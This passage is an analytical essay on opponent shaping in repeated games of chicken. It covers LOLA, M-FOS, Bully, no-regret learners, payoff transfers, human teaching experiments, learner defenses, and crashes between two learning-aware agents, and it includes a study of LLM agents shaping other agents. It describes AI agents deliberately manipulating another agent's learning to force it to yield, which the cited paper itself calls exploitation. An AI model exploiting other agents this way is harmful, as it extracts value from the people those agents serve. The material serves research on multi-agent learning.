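This is the most informative comparison in the study. It shows that when two naive learners play, their starting positions can decide who yields, as the theory predicts, and that the shaper's training overcame an unfavourable start. The control is imperfect because the naive player's counts reset with every game, while the shaper's continued through the whole trial.

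The experiment also does not rule out learning speed as an explanation for the results. In chicken, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's, and even smaller against the boldest opponent. A slow naive learner can beat a fast one without any shaping, because the fast one backs off before the slow one has changed much. Suppose two naive learners play Hutter's game with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, both starting with a 50% chance of going straight. After three steps, the fast learner goes straight 21% of the time and the slow one 48%. Going straight is the better choice against an opponent that does so less than 25% of the time, so the slow learner drifts up to going straight every time.

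This works only if both players start out going straight more often than they would at the mixed equilibrium. If they start below it, the fast learner is the first to go straight more often, and the slow one yields. In the language-model game, the mixed equilibrium is to go straight 1/7 of the time, and the opponents in the three starting-policy tests began well above that, between about 25% and 75%.

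The training curves count somewhat against this explanation. A slow learner would begin by backing off a little, whereas the shaper moved quickly towards going straight. Training a naive learner at the shaper's learning rate would be a cleaner test, but the paper reports no such run. The slow-learning objection does not apply to M-FOS, whose meta-policy can set a new policy before every episode.

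### How far the results reach

The language-model evidence comes from one small model. The paper lists this as a limitation, along with the restriction to two fixed actions. Larger models might shape better or be harder to shape, and agents that can talk might threaten, promise or negotiate before choosing. The grid experiment allowed more than two moves at each step but had no shaper. In the games with a shaper, each player could only swerve or go straight, and the payoffs were fixed.

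The shapers also faced favourable opponents. M-FOS trained on millions of encounters with the type of learner it was later scored against. Each language-model shaper played its final games against the same opponent it had trained beside, so the scores do not show whether it could make a new learner yield, or how many crashes that would take. The averages also leave out crashes during training, because the final games were played afterwards.

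In all of these pairings, the opponent had spent its training adjusting to its own payoffs, which shaping relies on. Lee and colleagues used fixed-policy players to train DUOS but did not enter any in the tournament. The experiments therefore do not show how long a shaper would keep crashing into an opponent that stopped learning while still going straight.

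## Who gains and who loses when the learner yields?

When a learner yields, the shaper usually gains and the learner usually loses, though not always by the same amount. Suppose both players in Hutter's game have been swerving, and then one becomes a shaper and the other yields. The shaper's payoff rises from 30 to 40 and the learner's falls from 30 to 0, so the learner loses three times what the shaper gains. In other versions of chicken, the shaper gains exactly what the learner loses. The gains and losses also depend on what would have happened without the shaper, because two ordinary learners seldom both keep swerving.

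### Adding up both players' payoffs

The pair's total under each outcome is:

| | Hutter's game | Hawk–dove | In letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 60 | V | 2R |
| One yields | 40 | V | T + S |
| Mixed equilibrium | 45 | V − V²/C | |
| Both go straight | −60 | V − C | 2P |

In hawk–dove, the two animals' payoffs add up to V unless they fight, which reduces the total by C. At the mixed equilibrium, both escalate in a fraction (V/C)² of contests, so fighting lowers their combined payoff by V²/C on average.

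Hutter's game gives players the same incentives as a hawk–dove contest with V = 20 and C = 80. But when only one player yields instead of both, the pair's total payoff falls by 20 in Hutter's game and stays the same in hawk–dove. This is because Hutter's table pays each player an extra 20 whenever the other swerves. A player's own choice doesn't affect that player's bonus, so a self-interested player ignores it, but a player who stops swerving takes away the opponent's bonus. How two agents play therefore doesn't show whether shaping reduces their total payoff.

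A general test needs a description of what the two players would have done without the shaper. Suppose they would both have swerved in a share a of rounds and crashed in a share c, with exactly one going straight in the rest. Once the learner always yields, the pair gets T + S in every round, so its total changes by

c(T + S − 2P) − a(2R − T − S).

The first term is what the pair gains from avoiding crashes, and it is never negative because T and S are both larger than P. The second is what the pair loses by giving up mutual swerving.

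In Hutter's game, replacing a naive learner with a shaper changes the players' total payoff by 100c − 20a, where c and a are the shares of rounds in which they would otherwise have crashed and both swerved. The total therefore rises only if there would have been more than one crash for every five rounds in which both swerved. At the mixed equilibrium there is one for every nine, so the total falls from 45 to 40. If each player goes straight half the time, they crash as often as they both swerve, and the total rises from 20 to 40. If two naive learners have already settled into a pure equilibrium, they never crash or both swerve, so replacing one of them with a shaper leaves the total at 40.

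When T + S equals 2R, as in hawk–dove, the second term vanishes. Shaping then moves payoff from one player to the other and raises the total only by preventing crashes. When T + S is less than 2R, shaping reduces the total payoff that mutual swerving would have produced.

T + S can also exceed 2R, in which case the pair does best when exactly one player yields. This happens in Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid game, where a second agent stepping aside only adds delay. A shaper that made its opponent step aside there would raise the total payoff compared with mutual avoidance.

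### What the published games show

Applying the test to the games in which researchers have trained shapers gives two kinds of result.

| Game | Both swerve | One yields | Both go straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| Lee and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | 4 | 4 | −10 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | −200 |

In the language-model game, the shaper changed which player yielded and got 1 and which got 3, but had almost no effect on their combined payoff. Two naive learners earned a total of 4.00 per round, and a shaper and its opponent earned 3.99. The total was 4.00 in each of the three tests with different starting policies.

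The opponent lost an even chance of getting the better role. Compared with the baseline, its payoff was 2 lower in the runs it would have won and the same in the runs where it would have yielded anyway.

Lu and colleagues' game is also a pure transfer. Apart from a few crashes, whatever M-FOS or LOLA gained there came from the learner.

In Lee and colleagues' game, by contrast, the pair gets 1 less per round when the learner yields than when both swerve. The pair's total was lower with the methods that most reliably got the learner to yield, M-FOS (4.89), SHAPER (4.90) and POLA-OM* (4.91), than with DUOS (5.25) or LOLA-OM (5.52). Reciprocator was an exception. It had the smallest lead over the learner but also the smallest total, 4.77, because the pair crashed in at least 4.6% of rounds.

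### How much the learner can lose and the shaper can win

A player who always swerves gets R or S in every round, so never less than S. No other strategy guarantees more, because a player who sometimes goes straight will sometimes crash if the opponent always goes straight. Only the crash payoff, P, is below S, so a learner can average less than S only by crashing. Occasional crashes are why learners who had almost always yielded scored slightly below S, with −1.03 in Lu and colleagues' tournament, where S is −1, and 0.98 in Lee and colleagues', where S is 1.

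A learner that has yielded therefore gets exactly what a careful player could guarantee itself against the most hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can push its opponent below that level. In the language-model version, a player could secure 1 per round by always defecting, but the shaper's opponent got only 0.10. In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the learner facing M-FOS scored −2.14, although constant defection never earns less than −2. According to Lu and colleagues, the learner's gradient steps don't reach its best reply in a single update, so M-FOS can keep changing its policy and stay ahead.

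In chicken, swerving is the learner's best reply to a shaper that drives straight, so the learner can finish learning and still swerve. The shaper therefore does not need to keep the learner from settling on a strategy. This makes the arrangement more durable than exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, and gives the learner less reason to leave it.

The shaper can earn at most T per round, the largest payoff in the game. Once the learner always swerves, the shaper gets T every round by going straight, so no subtler strategy can earn more.

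### The value of committing first

The Stackelberg value is the most that one player, the leader, can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, which may be random, before the other player picks a best reply. Economists use it to measure the advantage of moving first.

In Hutter's game, the leader can commit to going straight with probability p. If p is below 1/4, the other player's best reply is to go straight, and the leader gets −30p, which is 0 at best. If p is above 1/4, the best reply is to swerve, and the leader gets 30 + 10p, which is largest at p = 1. The Stackelberg value is therefore 40, which is T. In any game of chicken, committing to go straight makes swerving the other player's best reply and gives the leader T.

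A leader could also be much gentler. If p is just above 1/4, the other player still always swerves. The leader then gets about 32.5, which is 10 more than at the mixed equilibrium, and the follower gets about 22.5, roughly the same as at that equilibrium. Raising p to 1 adds another 7.5 to the leader's payoff and reduces the follower's to zero. A shaper that gave the learner's payoff more than a third of the weight it gave its own would therefore keep p just above 1/4.

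A commitment to go straight less often is harder to carry out, though. If the shaper goes straight with probability p = 0.3, the learner's slope is −2, compared with −30 at p = 1, so the learner backs off far more slowly. If p slips below 1/4, the learner starts going straight again. At exactly 1/4 the learner is indifferent. The usual definition of the Stackelberg value assumes that such ties are broken in the leader's favour, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cautions that a real learning algorithm may not do this. A shaper that always goes straight avoids the problem, because swerving is then better for the learner by 30.

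### Learners with no regret

The Stackelberg value assumes a follower who sees the commitment and replies perfectly. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a planning player can earn against a follower that only learns. They assume a no-regret learner, whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, against the same sequence of opponent moves. Many standard algorithms are no-regret, including exponential weights, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far.

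Deng and colleagues prove that the shaper can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any such learner, provided that, for any two of the learner's actions, each is sometimes better than the other. Chicken meets this condition, and the proof for it is short. Suppose the shaper always goes straight. Swerving would have earned the learner 0 in every round, so each round in which it goes straight adds 30 to its regret. If its average regret shrinks towards zero, so must the share of rounds in which it goes straight, and the shaper's average payoff approaches 40.

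*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds how fast this happens. With n rounds, k actions and payoffs spanning a range h, exponential weights has an expected regret per round of at most 2h√(ln k / n), if its learning rate suits the number of rounds. Hutter's payoffs span 70 and each player has two actions, so over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 1.2. The learner therefore goes straight, and crashes, in at most about 4% of rounds. The shaper averages at least 37.3 and the learner at least −1.2.

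None of this requires the shaper to know the learner's algorithm or to calculate its next step, as LOLA does. Hartline notes that a leader who plays the same strategy every round can lead any no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome, so Bully is enough against such a learner. More elaborate methods are worth using only if they reach that outcome faster or work against learners without the no-regret guarantee.

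In some games a planning player can earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues construct one in which the learner has three actions, Left, Mid and Right, and mostly plays whichever has the best record so far. The planner spends the first half of the game building up a good record for Left and a very bad one for Mid, then switches to a different action. Left soon becomes a losing choice, and Mid is now the best reply, but Mid's record is so poor that the learner plays Right instead, as the planner wants. The planner averages about 1 per round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

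Some learners can't be led this way. A no-swap-regret learner would have gained almost nothing by replacing any one of its actions with another in every round where it played that action. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. They also show that with only two actions, every no-regret learner is a no-swap-regret learner. In chicken, however, the Stackelberg value is already T, so even this guarantee doesn't stop the shaper from averaging T, the highest payoff in the game.

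The result covers one planner and one learner. It can fail with two learners, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the planner earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value.

### Why a learner with no regret can still lose

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, having no regret protects the learner well. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) explain in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that the learner's regret directly limits the planner's advantage in such games. The planner can still gain something while the learner adjusts. Their *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) treats the learner's regret as a reservoir that the planner can draw on, and finds that with the best learning rate the total taken grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero.

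In chicken, once the learner yields, the shaper gets 40 per round and the learner 0 for as long as they play, and the learner's regret stops growing. Regret compares the learner's payoff with what another action would have earned against the same moves by the shaper. Since the shaper goes straight, always going straight would have earned the learner −30 per round. This comparison doesn't account for the possibility that the shaper might have given up against a learner that held firm, or that a different opponent might have swerved. A learner can thus have zero regret while earning no more than it could have guaranteed itself by always swerving.

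### Has the shaper wronged the learner?

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes its shapers' behavior in chicken as exploitation, and its ethics statement lists manipulating another agent's learning for one-sided advantage as a risk of the technique. There is a good case for calling this exploitation. The shaper goes straight partly because of how the learner will react, and early on it does so against its own immediate interest. It gets the most that commitment can win, although a milder policy could have kept the learner swerving and left the learner with 22.5. In games like Hutter's, the shaper also gains less than the learner loses, at least if both would otherwise have swerved.

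The learner that yields is doing as well as it can against this opponent, since going straight would leave it worse off. The shaper hasn't lied to it or changed its payoffs. If both agents were naive learners, chance would have decided which one yielded, and it isn't obvious that losing the better role to a shaper is more unfair than losing it by chance.

Hartline raises a related difficulty in a discussion of price-fixing. A seller who commits to a high price, expecting rivals to follow, looks exactly like one who posts a high price without understanding its effect. Hartline therefore proposes to judge sellers by whether each is making a best reply, and counts both of these sellers as failing to compete. In chicken, going straight is the shaper's best reply as soon as the learner swerves more than three-quarters of the time, so by this standard the shaper would fail only during the opening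 rounds, and both players would pass for the rest of the game.

The learner's choice is sensible given what the shaper does, as the best-reply defence holds, but this doesn't justify the shaper's behaviour, because the shaper chose its policy knowing that the learner would adapt to it. How much the learner has lost depends on which opponent it would have faced instead. It gets an average of 20 less per round against the shaper than against an equally matched naive learner in Hutter's game, but no less than against an opponent that goes straight out of habit.

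## When does forcing a learner to yield cost more than it wins?

Forcing a learner to yield loses more than it wins when the game ends before the gains from the better role have made up for the crashes. In Hutter's game, making up for them can take anywhere from a handful of rounds to well over a hundred, depending mostly on how fast the learner adapts and how aggressively it starts.

### Counting the crashes

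After each round, a learner that uses exponential weights (also called multiplicative weights) works out how much more it would have earned by going straight than by swerving, multiplies the difference by its learning rate, and adds the result to its log-odds of going straight. Against a player who always goes straight, the difference is −30, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the log-odds fall by 0.3 a round.

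The learner goes straight with probability 50% in the first round, then 43%, 35%, 29%, 23% and so on. These probabilities add up to 2.57 expected crashes, however long the game lasts. In each crash, the shaper gets −30 instead of the 40 it would get if the learner swerved, so it loses 70 per crash and about 180 in expectation over the whole game. If both players would otherwise have swerved, the shaper gains 10 in each round where the learner yields, and its total moves ahead in the 18th round.

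That comparison overstates the alternative's payoff, because this learner would not keep swerving. Against a player who always swerves, going straight earns it 40 instead of 30, so its log-odds of going straight rise by 0.1 a round. A player who swerved every time would earn only about 215 against it, even over an endless game. Going straight overtakes always swerving in the fifth round. The 18-round figure applies only if something else, such as a threat on each side, would have kept both players swerving.

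The shaper loses much more against a learner with a bolder starting habit. With log-odds of 6, the learner goes straight 99.75% of the time at first and needs 20 rounds of crashing to come down to even odds. The shaper should expect 20.5 crashes and a loss of 1,435, which takes 144 rounds to recover if the alternative was mutual swerving. That alternative is even less realistic with such a learner. A shaper that gave way would get almost nothing, and going straight comes out ahead of giving way from the 36th round.

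For any starting point, the expected number of crashes is close to

ln(1 + e^ℓ) / (ε(S − P)) + q₀/2,

where ℓ is the learner's starting log-odds of going straight, q₀ is the same thing as a probability, and ε is its learning rate. The second term is there because the learner adjusts once a round and not continuously. Multiplying by T − P gives the shaper's cost, and dividing that by T − R gives roughly the number of rounds needed to recover it.

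| Learner | Crash payoff | Expected crashes | Shaper's cost | Rounds to beat mutual swerving | Learner's loss in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, rate 0.01 | −30 | 2.6 | 180 | 18 | 77 |
| Log-odds 6, rate 0.01 | −30 | 20.5 | 1,435 | 144 | 615 |
| Even odds, rate 0.001 | −30 | 23.4 | 1,635 | 162 | 701 |
| Even odds, rate 0.01 | −5 | 14.1 | 635 | 59 | 71 |
| Even odds, rate 0.01 | −90 | 1.0 | 135 | 14 | 94 |

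Surprisingly, the last two rows show that a worse crash can reduce the shaper's total loss from teaching the learner to yield. With a crash payoff of −5, each crash changes the learner so little that the shaper has to go through fourteen of them. A payoff of −90 moves the learner three times as fast as Hutter's does. Making the crash worse stops helping once a single crash is enough to make the learner yield. At −1,000, the learner swerves from the second round on, but there is an even chance of a crash in the first round, and the shaper loses about 520 on average. The calculation also assumes that the shaper survives every crash and can average over them, which a real driver could not.

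How long the game lasts matters just as much. *Reputation Effects* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains the general result that a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones gets its Stackelberg payoff as δ, the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one, approaches 1. If it always plays the committed action, its opponents eventually expect that action and reply accordingly. In Hutter's game, against the learner in the first row, going straight beats permanent mutual swerving only if δ is above about 0.93. If δ is the chance of another round, that threshold corresponds to an average game of about 14 rounds.

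At a learning rate of zero, the opponent never yields, and no horizon is long enough.

### M-FOS against LOLA

In Lu and colleagues' chicken tournament, where a crash scores −100 and the better role scores 1, M-FOS beat every opponent except LOLA. LOLA scored 0.87 and M-FOS scored −0.94, so M-FOS yielded. When M-FOS also learned its opening policy, instead of starting from a random one, the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

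Going first mattered because LOLA's first update, against most random policies, makes it go straight with high probability. If M-FOS opens at random, it can't control the policy that this update responds to, and LOLA is already going straight by the time M-FOS makes its first choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA then keeps going straight whatever its opponent does. From then on, M-FOS loses 1 per episode by yielding and would lose 100 by going straight, so it is right to yield.

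M-FOS sets its opening policy before LOLA's first update. The earlier example with Hutter's payoffs showed that first-order LOLA backs off from an opponent that already goes straight nearly all the time, and an M-FOS agent can exploit this by opening with going straight.

Lu and colleagues don't describe the opening policy that M-FOS learned, but a simple explanation fits the scores. Suppose M-FOS always goes straight, while LOLA goes straight half the time in the first episode, as a random policy does on average, and swerves in the other 99 episodes. M-FOS then gets −49.5 in the first episode and 1 in each of the rest. The averages are 0.495 for M-FOS and −1.495 for LOLA, which round to the published scores.

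On this reading, M-FOS took a one-time loss equal to half a crash. That is far more than the 0.03 per episode it lost to crashes against the naive learner, but in every later episode it scored 2 more than it would have by yielding. It would have made up the loss in the 26th of 100 episodes. In a run of 20 episodes, M-FOS would have done better to yield to LOLA.

Choosing the starting policy isn't enough on its own, however. M-MAML also does this, but it learns naively from then on, and it lost to LOLA.

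### Teaching an opponent

Economists and computer scientists studied this behaviour long before LOLA, usually calling it teaching. A player teaches by accepting a worse payoff now to change what the opponent does later.

Littman and Stone's Bully strategy is the simplest kind of teacher. In their game of chicken, both players get 3 if they swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Over 100 repetitions, Bully averaged 3.375 against a simple Q-learner. It fell short of 3.5 only because the learner's random exploration still caused occasional crashes, each of which lowered Bully's payoff by 2.5. Two simple Q-learners playing each other averaged 2.45 each, with wide variation between runs depending on which one got the better role.

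These averages cover only the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, so they leave out whatever Bully lost while the learner was still going straight. That hardly matters over 30,000 rounds, but it might matter a great deal over 30.

Littman and Stone also tested a strategy called Godfather, which offers a deal and enforces it with a threat. In chicken, it swerves as long as the opponent swerves, and if the opponent goes straight, it goes straight in response. Against a Q-learner that could remember its own last move, Godfather averaged 2.95, almost the full 3 for mutual swerving. Bully's advantage over Godfather is therefore about 0.43 a round, so Bully needs about six rounds to make up for each crash. The learner also gets almost 3 against Godfather, about twice what it gets for yielding.

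There is some evidence that human players teach their opponents, but it is mixed. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, modelled a population in which some people adapt to past results and others, called sophisticated, know that their opponents adapt. This model described and predicted choices better than one with only adaptive players. A follow-up, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2006), used 28 experimental sessions of trust and entry games. Most long-run players were sophisticated, and short-run players became more sophisticated with experience.

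In *Dumbing down rational players*, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) looked for teaching in a game with three options, two of which form a game of chicken with unequal payoffs. They had 76 people play it for 30 rounds. T, R, S and P were 44, 40, 30 and 10 for one type of player, and 60, 52, 46 and 20 for the other. The third option offered a compromise equilibrium that paid the same as both swerving, so winning at chicken would earn the first type 4 more per round than the compromise, and the second type 8 more.

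Some players kept one partner throughout, and others met a randomly drawn opponent every round. Before each round, everyone forecast the opponent's choice and earned a little extra for accuracy. This let Terracol and Vaksmann identify the rounds in which a player went straight although another option was the better reply to their own forecast. Players of the second type did this in an average of 6.6 rounds out of 30 with a fixed partner and 4.0 with changing opponents. Players of the first type did it about equally often in both conditions (4.7 and 5.0). Teaching thus appeared mainly when it had time to work and the gain from success was large enough. It also faded more sharply towards the end with fixed partners, though the statistical support for this is weak (p = 0.08).

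Of the 17 fixed pairs, six settled on the equilibrium favoured by one player, six on the one favoured by the other, two on the compromise and three on none of these. Players of the second type went straight against their own forecasts in 26% of rounds in the pairs where they won, and in 12% where they lost. Persistence seems to have helped them win, but this comparison rests on twelve pairs, and some of the losers may have given up early because their partners were more stubborn.

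Terracol and Vaksmann also cite less encouraging results. Dürsch and colleagues had people compete in a simulated market against computers running standard learning rules. The people often tried to exploit the program, and succeeded unless it was an imitator. Dürsch and colleagues found little teaching in data on people playing the same kind of market game against each other.

A shaper facing people should also worry about how strongly they will resist backing down. In a laboratory study described in the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*, 37% of players in a one-round game of chicken chose to carry on rather than back down. In the last stage of a four-round version with the same final payoffs, 79% carried on. Some of the difference is probably due to selection, since players who had already refused to back down three times were unlikely to be timid. But those are the people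 a shaper faces in the fourth round of a standoff, and they resemble the learner at log-odds 6 more than the one at even odds.

### What the learner can do about it

A learner isn't safe just because it always converges to an equilibrium. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the agents. An algorithm is a poor choice if it gives the other side a reason to switch to a different one. In Hutter's game, exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.01 gives the other side a reason to deploy Bully if the game will last more than a few rounds.

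Knowing that it is being taught doesn't by itself help the learner, because swerving is still its best reply. To protect itself, the learner has to choose an action with a lower immediate payoff than swerving.

Adapting slowly is the easiest such measure. Littman and Stone describe chicken between clever players as a contest to "hold off learning until the last possible moment". If the learner in the first row of the table cuts its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, going straight overtakes always swerving in the 36th round instead of the fifth. If the run is short, this can deter a shaper that compares totals over the whole run, as M-FOS does. It doesn't deter Bully, which ignores its crash losses, so the learner loses 701 in crashes instead of 77 and still yields.

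In zero-sum games, learning slowly only helps the opponent. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that a shaper who repeats one fixed strategy in these games can earn a one-off gain inversely proportional to the learning rate, because a slow learner takes longer to drop its bad replies. Noisy payoff estimates or a gradually falling learning rate don't fully protect the learner there either. Slowness has deterrent value in chicken only because the slow learner's bad replies are crashes, which hurt the shaper too.

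A threat is more precise. Suppose the learner swerves whenever the shaper swerved in the previous round, and goes straight with some probability whenever the shaper went straight. If that probability is 1/3, a shaper that always goes straight averages 16.7 per round after the first. One that alternates between going straight and swerving averages 30, the same as it would get from always swerving. Any probability above 1/3 therefore makes always swerving the best policy for a patient shaper.

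The learner loses much less this way than with Godfather's response of always going straight. Against a shaper that ignores the threat, it gets 10 a round less than it would by yielding, instead of 30 less. If the threat works, the learner gets 30 a round instead of 0. *Stackelberg punishment and bully-proofing autonomous vehicles* takes the same approach more generally, computing the behaviour that punishes the other player enough while lowering the punisher's own payoff as little as possible.

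However, every crash pushes an ordinary learner's log-odds towards swerving, so a learner that kept updating its response to aggression would soon stop carrying out its threat. To keep carrying it out, the learner has to exempt that response from learning, which leaves it with no protection against an opponent that will never change.

The imitators in the experiment by Dürsch and colleagues have a cruder version of the same defence. In chicken, a player who copies whoever earned more in the last round will go straight after yielding to an opponent that went straight. Nobody can teach such a player to yield, because it never looks for its best reply. Against Bully, it would crash in every round after the first few.

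Finally, a learner could respond only when it detects the push. While the learner goes straight more than a quarter of the time, an opponent that keeps going straight gives up short-run payoff, which is a sign of either teaching or habit. Starting from even odds with a learning rate of 0.01, the learner has only four rounds to notice. From the fifth round, going straight is the opponent's best reply, and a shaper looks just like an ordinary learner that has settled into the bold role. Four rounds are also weak evidence, because an opponent that goes straight at random half the time would do so in all four with probability 1/16.

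At a rate of 0.001 the window is 37 rounds, which is long enough, but the learner should expect to crash in about 14 of them and lose over 400. Even then it could not tell a shaper, which might respond to a threat, from an opponent that goes straight out of habit and would not respond. If it threatens a habitual opponent with a one-in-three response, it loses 10 a round for as long as they play.

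## What happens when two learning-aware agents both try it?

When two LOLA agents play chicken, they usually crash. Each goes straight because it predicts that the other is about to learn to swerve. That prediction is right against a naive learner but wrong against another LOLA agent. LOLA's update rule has no step that compares the prediction with what the opponent did.

### LOLA against LOLA

Lu and colleagues also paired LOLA with itself in their chicken tournament, and the average score was −85.96. A crash scores −100 for each player. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. Every outcome except a crash therefore averages 0 across the two players, so the agents must have crashed in about 86% of play.

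The other learners did far better against copies of themselves. Two naive learners averaged 0, two M-FOS agents −0.01 and two M-MAML agents −0.15. LOLA's poor performance against itself is also specific to chicken. In the same tournament's repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.09, close to the −1 they would have earned by always cooperating.

Lu and colleagues attribute the crashes to the same behavior that let LOLA beat M-FOS: it starts going straight after its first update and apparently continues to do so. Most learners give way, but a second LOLA agent also goes straight. Lu and colleagues also criticize LOLA more generally because two LOLA agents each wrongly model the other as a naive learner.

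The scores pose an awkward choice for anyone deciding which of two learning rules to deploy:

| Score of the agent at the left | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0 | −0.97 |
| **LOLA** | 0.94 | −85.96 |

These four numbers have the ordering T > R > S > P, so choosing a learning rule is itself a game of chicken. Each agent does best when it alone uses LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Foerster and colleagues found that each agent gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, and concluded that a pair of LOLA agents is stable, at least among rules that follow gradients. In chicken, an agent that faces LOLA gains about 85 points per episode by switching back to naive learning.

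### The same update on both sides

The worked update below, a calculation from even odds rather than a published experiment, shows how such a crash can start and why it can last. It uses Hutter's payoffs and gives each agent a single number, its log-odds of going straight. Both agents use first-order LOLA with all three terms, and the learning and look-ahead rates are both 1. In the published set-ups, by contrast, Foerster and colleagues' rule leaves out anticipation, Hutter's agents have four numbers each and can predict one another's moves, and Lu and colleagues used a much worse crash payoff and random starting points.

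Against a naive learner, the shaper's log-odds of going straight rose by 35 while the learner's fell by 2.5. When both agents are shapers, each predicts that the other's log-odds will fall by 2.5, but both rise by 35. Each then swerves with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so they crash and get −30 each in practically every round.

At this point each agent would earn 30 more by swerving. The look-ahead terms no longer prevent it from backing off, because they shrink even faster than own gain as the opponent's probability approaches 100%. But the steps are tiny, as they were for a shaper facing an opponent that never swerves. The next update lowers each agent's log-odds by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and at that pace they would need some 50 trillion updates to get back to even odds. In the single-precision arithmetic that much machine-learning software uses by default, a probability this close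 to 1 rounds to exactly 1, the gradient becomes exactly 0, and the agents stop learning. Dropping the anticipation term, as Foerster and colleagues do, gives a first jump of 28.75 and a wait of about 100 billion updates.

The flat-gradient explanation is that the agents crash because they overshoot into a region where their payoff hardly responds to small changes in their parameters, not because crashing suits them. A learner that moves in proportion to the gradient can't get out of that region.

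A small difference between the players doesn't prevent this. If one starts at 52.5% and the other at 47.5%, their log-odds rise by about 36 and 33, and both get stuck. A larger difference can prevent it. If one agent starts at 10% and the other at 40%, both first updates are still positive but smaller, and the agents land at about 96% and 99.4%. At 96%, the first agent's updates are still large enough to move it. Its next update takes it down to 86%, and the one after that to 15%, while the second agent hardly moves. The pair crashes for a couple of rounds and then reaches an equilibrium.

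### What changes with small steps

The jump of 35 is a product of the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the look-ahead rate still at 1, each agent makes the same calculation but moves only a hundredth as far. Suppose one starts at 52.5% and the other at 50%:

| Updates | First agent goes straight | Second agent goes straight | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 50% | 26% |
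| 10 | 87% | 82% | 72% |
| 20 | 92% | 83% | 76% |
| 40 | 96% | 74% | 71% |
| 60 | 98% | 46% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 11% | 11% |

Both agents still push towards going straight, and for about 50 updates they crash more often than not. But the second agent's probability of going straight peaks at about 83%, and then it learns to swerve. The look-ahead terms in its update shrink as the first agent's probability nears 100%, because they depend on how much the first agent's policy can still change. Eventually the penalty for crashing outweighs them.

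If the two agents started exactly equal, they would converge to each going straight about 91% of the time, crashing in 82% of rounds and averaging −21. This point is unstable, like the mixed equilibrium for naive learners, but much more aggressive. Near it, with a learning rate of 0.01, any gap between the two agents' log-odds grows by about 4% per update, or tenfold every 58 updates. Two such agents therefore don't settle into constant crashing, although they may spend a long time near this point, with heavy losses.

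The two agents keep crashing only if their first jump is big enough to reach the flat region. With a learning rate of 0.1, they would undo the jump within about ten updates. They would need about 180 updates at 0.2 and about 4,000 at 0.3. Lu and colleagues ran 100 updates with a learning rate of 1, and Hutter ran 1,000 at the same rate.

These results assume that the agents adjust log-odds. If they adjusted their probabilities directly, the crash would be harder to escape, even though the gradient would never go flat. When both agents always go straight, each agent's own gain is −30 and the two look-ahead terms add up to 4,000 times the look-ahead rate. Any look-ahead rate above 0.0075 therefore makes going straight look better to both, and the crash is a true resting point however small the steps. At a rate of 0.01, each agent predicts at every update that the other will drop from 100% to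 70%, but the other never does. Two agents that started at 52.5% and 50% would both reach 100% and stay there.

The same first-order rule can therefore produce a permanent crash in two ways. When the agents update log-odds, each agent's incentive to push fades, but by then its steps are too small to bring it back. When they update probabilities, each agent could easily go back, but its mistaken forecast gives it an incentive to stay at every update.

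It is less clear which of these happened in the tournament. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, first-order LOLA with log-odds makes an even bigger first jump, +144 from even odds, because a worse crash makes the opponent's predicted retreat steeper. Lu and colleagues drew each agent's starting log-odds from a standard normal distribution, which puts most starting probabilities between 27% and 73%. By a rough numerical estimate, about five in six such pairs would get stuck in the flat region for an entire 100-update run, close to the 86% implied by the published score.

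The match is suggestive, but Lu and colleagues do not give this explanation, and their paper gives the exact LOLA formula, without the straight-line approximation. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) used the same payoffs and found that first-order LOLA crashed at high look-ahead rates while exact LOLA swerved. Lu and colleagues may have run a first-order version, or another difference between the two set-ups may explain the result.

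### Arrogance on a tandem

Four years before that tournament, Letcher and colleagues had found the same failing in a simpler game and named it. They describe a tandem bicycle whose two riders face opposite ways. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if x is roughly −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Written as payoffs, the game is

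V₁ = −(x + y)² + 2x

V₂ = −(x + y)² + 2y.

Two naive learners stop adjusting when x + y = 1. Their payoffs then add up to 0, however they split the pedalling.

Two first-order LOLA riders start at the same point, with learning and look-ahead rates of 0.1. Own gain is zero, and anticipation is also zero because neither rider expects the other to move. If the first rider pushes one unit harder, a naive partner's next step would be 0.2 lower, and each unit the partner eases off is worth 2 to the first rider at this point. The shaping term is therefore 0.4, so the first rider pushes harder. The second rider makes the same calculation and pushes harder too.

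They stop when the cost of straining against each other has caught up with the imagined benefit. Letcher and colleagues work out where that is. With α for the shared rate,

x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α),

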